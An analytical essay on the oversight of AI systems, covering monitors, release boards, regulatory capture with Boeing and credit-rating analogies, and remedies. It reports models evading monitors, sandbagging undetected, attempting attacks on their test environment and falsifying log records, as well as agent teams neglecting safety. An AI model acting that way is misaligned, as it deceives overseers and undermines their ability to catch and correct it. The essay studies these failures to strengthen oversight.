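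Astra appears to be such a model. It reveals less in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if a model becomes harder to monitor, it can receive fewer flags without misbehaving less. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80% of cases, producing 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80% of cases, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%.

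A test that doesn't rely on the model's reasoning can help separate these explanations. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is better evidence that Astra's conduct has improved, unless Astra behaved well because it suspected a trap.

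The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is concerned that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

Monitors that read actions instead of reasoning have a related weakness, which is that they depend on an accurate record. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. Both could be right if the investigators received a different version of the logs. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

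## How veto layers fail and are captured, compared across types and industries

OpenAI's failures in July 2026 came mostly from gaps in monitoring and from staff who underestimated what they saw. A safeguard can also fail through capture, when an interested party has steered the people who run it. Both kinds of failure let a dangerous action go ahead, so they look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Better tools help overseers who make mistakes but do little about those who serve someone else's interests.

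### What counts as capture

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Regulatory capture has been associated with Stigler ever since, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

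Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Every rule benefits someone, so critics can always find a winner. Under their stricter test, a critic must first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic must also give evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

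In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that capture occurs.

By this test, few of the AI cases so far amount to proven capture. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June made an error. The lack of staff at OpenAI's safety committee is underfunding, unless somebody kept it understaffed to weaken it. Government testers and the Commerce Secretary may have disagreed honestly about Fable 5. Amazon had possible motives to influence the government, and OpenAI's overlapping boards create an opportunity for influence, but neither fact shows that a decision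 changed. Fable's hidden safeguard may have served Anthropic's commercial interests, but there was no separate overseer for Anthropic to influence.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the test will miss some real capture, because intent is hard to document. That is a bigger problem inside an AI company, where deliberations are confidential, than in a public agency. It is also harder to say what the public interest requires of an AI company. For public agencies, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that scholars could use the statutes Congress has passed. The nearest equivalent for a release board is the company's published safety framework, which the company can rewrite. So a lack of proof of capture is weak evidence that a board is independent, and a company doesn't need proof of past capture to justify protecting its board against it.

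Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, an interested party makes oversight less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the oversight were scrapped or replaced. If commercial pressure led a company to loosen a filter so that it stopped 60 of 100 dangerous actions instead of 80, that would be weak capture. It could become strong capture if customers trusted the filter so much that they dropped better checks of their own. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer than weak capture.

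People who accuse AI companies of capture sometimes mean opposite things, though a company could try both at once. David Sacks complained that Dario Amodei's licensing-style proposal was capture of the kind Stigler described, in which a large company seeks rules that burden its rivals. Critics of weak safety committees usually mean what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets its overseers to apply the rules less strictly.

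### Five veto layers compared

| Veto layer | Typical error | Who can bend it, and how | Would outsiders notice? | How fast can people correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Blocks harmless requests on a sensitive subject, misses dangers its designers didn't foresee | Company staff, by changing its rules or threshold | They notice extra blocks, but rarely extra misses | In a day for "What is protein?", in two months for Fable's biology filter |
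| Monitor | Doesn't run where the danger is, or raises an alert that staff misread | The company, by exempting products or tests; the model, by writing down less of its reasoning | Seldom, unless harm becomes public | In minutes for one pause, but OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs of its 2026 incident |
| User approval | Approves out of habit | The company, through defaults and the wording of prompts; the agent, through the commands it chooses | They can see the defaults, but not how carefully people approve | At once for one user, or with the next update for everyone |
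| Release board | Never sees the model, or sees only the evidence management chose | Executives, through exemptions, appointments and staffing | Seldom, because its proceedings are confidential | In days or weeks before launch; afterwards it may need a power to recall |
| Government | Acts late, or on second-hand evidence | Companies, through information and lobbying; officials with political aims | Often, through hearings, letters and lawsuits, though the evidence may stay secret | In a day to stop Fable, in nearly three weeks to let it return |

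The layers that people can correct fastest are also the ones they can weaken fastest. An employee can fix or loosen a classifier overnight, and users would have little reason to complain about a looser one. Governments are slower and more exposed to political pressure, but they leave more evidence. The release board has the worst combination of weaknesses, because a few executives can influence it and outsiders may learn of this only years later, as they did from the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo.

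### Capturing the layer or the training

A veto layer is probably easier to capture than a model's training. One person with the right access could change the layer's threshold in minutes, leaving the model's other behaviour as it was. Training a frontier model takes many people and a lot of computing, and a crude attempt to slant the model would probably affect other behaviour that testers check. A short round of extra training takes far fewer resources, though, so the difference in difficulty may be smaller for someone who wants only a narrow change.

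Capturing a model's training could do more harm, and for longer, than capturing a filter. A captured filter can only make wrong decisions about what to block, whereas a captured model could slant any answer it gives. An auditor can compare a filter's threshold with last month's, but nobody can reliably detect a hidden loyalty by reading a model's weights. Restoring the old setting repairs the filter, while repairing the model requires finding the problem and retraining, and existing copies of the weights keep the fault. This is a judgement based on how the systems work, since no experiment has compared the two.

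The boundary between a model and its filters isn't firm. If a company trains its model on a captured filter's verdicts, the bias passes into the model. Fable's hidden safeguard changed answers without retraining the model or blocking anything, so an auditor who examined only the weights and the visible filters would have missed it.

### A map of controls inside an AI laboratory

Whoever writes the rules a filter enforces is therefore an obvious target for capture, and AI companies rarely say who that is. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such gaps using three methods from other dangerous industries. They studied a made-up but typical laboratory that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They reconstructed the laboratory's safeguards from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other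 company documents, and law.

With the first method, they listed every control action and asked who performs it, what it acts on, and how that person or program learns whether it worked. Their map has 15 controllers: five AI systems, such as monitors and code reviewers, four pieces of infrastructure, such as sandboxes, and six human roles. These take part in 21 control relationships. Four of the 21 have no named owner:

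- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model can reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it for the authorities
- pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Five of the 21 have no stated feedback. They include the powers of the executive in charge of safety to decide how far to scale up models and to allow temporary internal use before an audit is complete. The executive has no stated way to learn whether such a decision turned out well.

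On Carlucci and colleagues' map, one named executive role can both widen and restrict a model's deployment, but nobody in particular has the job of pulling back a model already in use. Their finding that no named role can narrow deployment is therefore slightly overstated. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that such gaps can matter in practice.

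The second method starts from the control actions and looks for ways each could cause harm. Someone may fail to take an action, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time, or stop too soon. For instance, even if every component works, an order to shut down an agent may come too late because the alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure took too long.

With the third method, Carlucci and colleagues asked how safeguards that work as designed could still decay in ordinary use. They describe four patterns:

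- Under pressure to work faster, staff loosen several safeguards at once, each for a sensible reason.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitors remain tuned to the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

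The first pattern can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. If three independent safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous actions, 0.8% get past all three. If each one's miss rate rises to 30%, 2.7% get past, more than three times as many. The outcome resembles corrosive capture, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture because nobody intended it. Anthropic already partly remedies the fourth pattern by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode.

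Carlucci and colleagues didn't establish that any of these weaknesses exist in a real laboratory. A company may have an owner for each task without publishing the name, and other analysts could draw a different map from the same documents. The third method assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The findings are most useful as a list of questions for each company to answer.

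In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) worry about the same slow decay. They argue that the most serious failures weaken the ability to catch later ones, for example when human review continues in name but reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

Aviation has an official finding of capture. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but it delegated many of the checks to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives.

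The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records.

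Some of the evidence shows an uninformed regulator rather than a captured one. According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorized representative raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but never passed it to the FAA. Boeing also didn't share a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. Boeing considered that delay catastrophic, and federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The rules didn't require Boeing to disclose the result, so even a completely independent FAA official couldn't have acted on it.

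Other evidence comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Career FAA officials told the committee that their managers had overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's urging. In those cases Boeing acted, and a safety decision changed in its favour. The charge of capture is reasonable for some FAA decisions, but concealment and bad assumptions may explain much of what went wrong with the flight software.

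Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice within five months. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a much milder case of the same problem, because the company's main safety framework would probably have allowed it.

The safety staff of an AI company resemble Boeing's representatives, because they check products that their own employer wants to sell. But Boeing's representatives acted for a public agency, the FAA, which could refuse certification and take back the work it had delegated. No American or European agency has to approve an AI model before launch, so an AI company's safety staff have no equivalent agency to report to. The FAA also had decades of accident data and detailed standards for what an aircraft must withstand, which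 AI safety lacks. AI companies are better placed in one respect, because they can switch off a model on their own servers within hours.

### Rating agencies and the issuers who pay them

Credit-rating agencies are a closer match for the outside firms that AI companies hire to test their models. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank that issued a mortgage-backed bond usually chose the agency and paid its fee. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so an agency that withheld a top grade could shut a bond out of much of the market. But the bank could then take its business to another agency.

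In its 2011 report, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the failures of credit rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction." Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and it eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated that highly in 2006. The commission blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, a lack of resources and weak public oversight.

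Only part of that list is capture. A flawed model would have produced bad ratings even if investors had paid for them. Another agency, Standard & Poor's, provides more direct evidence. In a 2015 settlement with the US Justice Department, it acknowledged that its decisions about updating one of its rating models had depended partly on how an update would affect its business with issuers. Commercial interest influenced the standard itself, much as if a company had loosened a classifier to keep a customer. Issuers may not have had to ask, because the agency could foresee what would drive them away.

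AI companies also choose and pay many of their outside testers, including the four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards. There is no public evidence that any of the four softened its findings, and the fee alone wouldn't prove it. Testers have less power than a rating agency, since a company can usually launch its model whatever they find. Their work is also harder to check afterwards. Defaults eventually showed which ratings were wrong, but a model that has caused no disaster may have been safe or just lucky.

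### How extra safeguards can make people careless

One response to an unreliable checker is to add another. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about guards at nuclear plants by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes three ways this can backfire. The new safeguard may fail for the same reason as the old one, as AI judges with shared blind spots do. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organisation may also take bigger risks because it feels better protected. NASA managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in unusually cold weather in 1986 partly because they believed a backup seal would hold if the first failed.

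Adding a second layer can do harm if it makes the people behind each layer less careful. In the earlier filter example, one layer let through 20 of 100 dangerous actions, and two independent layers let through four. But if people relax and each layer catches only half, 25 get through. Each layer must catch about 55% for the two together to match one careful layer. Bolder use can also cancel the benefit. If a company trusts its two good layers so much that it lets agents attempt five times as many dangerous actions, 20 get through again.

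This arithmetic doesn't show that people relax this much. Yan's experiment only hints that they do, since participants with a model's help stopped slightly less overreach than those without it.

AI agents can also leave problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, because even a perfect one would have cost $1,480 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

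Each team had a manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's, or roughly 16 more missed cases among the 28 in the test. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or of one task alone, to predict how safe a team will be.

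Much of the gap in the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The gap fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours account for about 84% of the gap, though a statistical adjustment can't prove that they caused it. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

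Adding vetoes didn't reliably help. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before the coder could finish, but the results stayed unsafe even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole. Giving one coder responsibility for the whole program's safety and permission to change any file raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points. This combination was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the second task.

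The successful version combined responsibility with authority. A reviewer could reject one part of the program, but the safety lead could also repair a fault that no single part contained. The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks deliberately set safety against cost. A higher safety score also meant treating more patients who didn't have sepsis. Companies still have a reason to name one owner for the safety of a whole system instead of adding another reviewer to each part. Human organisations may respond differently, but the four unowned tasks on Carlucci and colleagues' map are an obvious place to try a single owner.

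### Four remedies and their records

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to pay for outside supervisors through a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own supervisor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, gives good evidence for this idea. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

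The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pay alone mattered. Rechecking was possible because anyone can measure smoke again, whereas two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. Independent pay is also not enough by itself, since the House committee found capture at the FAA even though the agency's officials didn't work for Boeing.

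The power to stop has a mixed record because its holders may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it used many of those powers but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A drill would show whether a stop works technically and whether staff know who may order it, but not whether someone will give the order when it would cost billions. Past decisions, such as the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested, are better evidence of that.

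Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a record of every serious decision that names anyone who overrode a warning. Such a log would make Carpenter and Moss's test much easier to apply, because it would show when a decision changed and who changed it. Where the log goes also matters, because the FAA could not use the Boeing representative's 2016 concern while it stayed inside Boeing. Personal blame can also distort decisions, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose judging whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not how it turned out. That seems fair, though a careful executive could still document an excuse for an unreasonable decision.

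In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. The usefulness of this access will depend largely on what it covers. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, had no remit to examine OpenAI's own response. Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving auditors confidential figures on how long staff take to act on alerts, how much code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. Regular figures could reveal a slow decline in oversight that a single inspection would miss.

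For an AI company, the remedies with the best evidence are having reviewers appointed independently and paid independently. Outside access is the most urgent remedy, because the others depend on someone knowing what happened. The power to stop a model and a log do little good if an executive can keep the dangerous model off the reviewers' list.

### Fifty older mechanisms

To support these proposals, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of letting someone say no, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. They sorted them by the questions they put to AI companies. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, thirteen concern outside checks, and ten concern whether checking can keep pace. Eight apply to all three, and five concern publicity.

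The paper's main historical claim is that almost every mechanism began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. If so, an AI company could start alone too. But the paper lists only each mechanism's name, category, basic idea and a reference, so readers can't check the claim from the list. Some entries count against it. The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree before they could inspect each other's missile sites, and a committee of supervisors from many countries wrote the modern rules on bank capital. Several other entries are laws that bound a whole industry at once. The claim would offer little guidance to a single company if a parliament counted as "one party".

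The selection of examples is also a problem. A list of famous institutions is unlikely to include rules that one party tried and nobody copied, so even an accurate history of all fifty wouldn't show how often going first succeeds. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the examples are illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Two of the six entries they link to independent supervision, Enron's auditor and the 737 MAX, are failures.

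Some individual lessons are also weaker than they sound. One entry describes the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, an official who argued against every proposed saint. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, and the Church then created saints much faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that removing a "no" raises output. But the same pope reformed the office and canonized the new saints, so a wish for more saints could explain both.

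The paper's first practical step, which doesn't depend on the history, is for a company to publish a list of who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can override each of those decisions, and who must hear about an override. The list would fill some of the gaps Carlucci and colleagues found and reveal little that helps competitors build better models. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect customers and investors to reward the first company that publishes one, but offer no data to support this. They admit that if buyers don't ask for such a list, the first company will bear the burden and get nothing in return.
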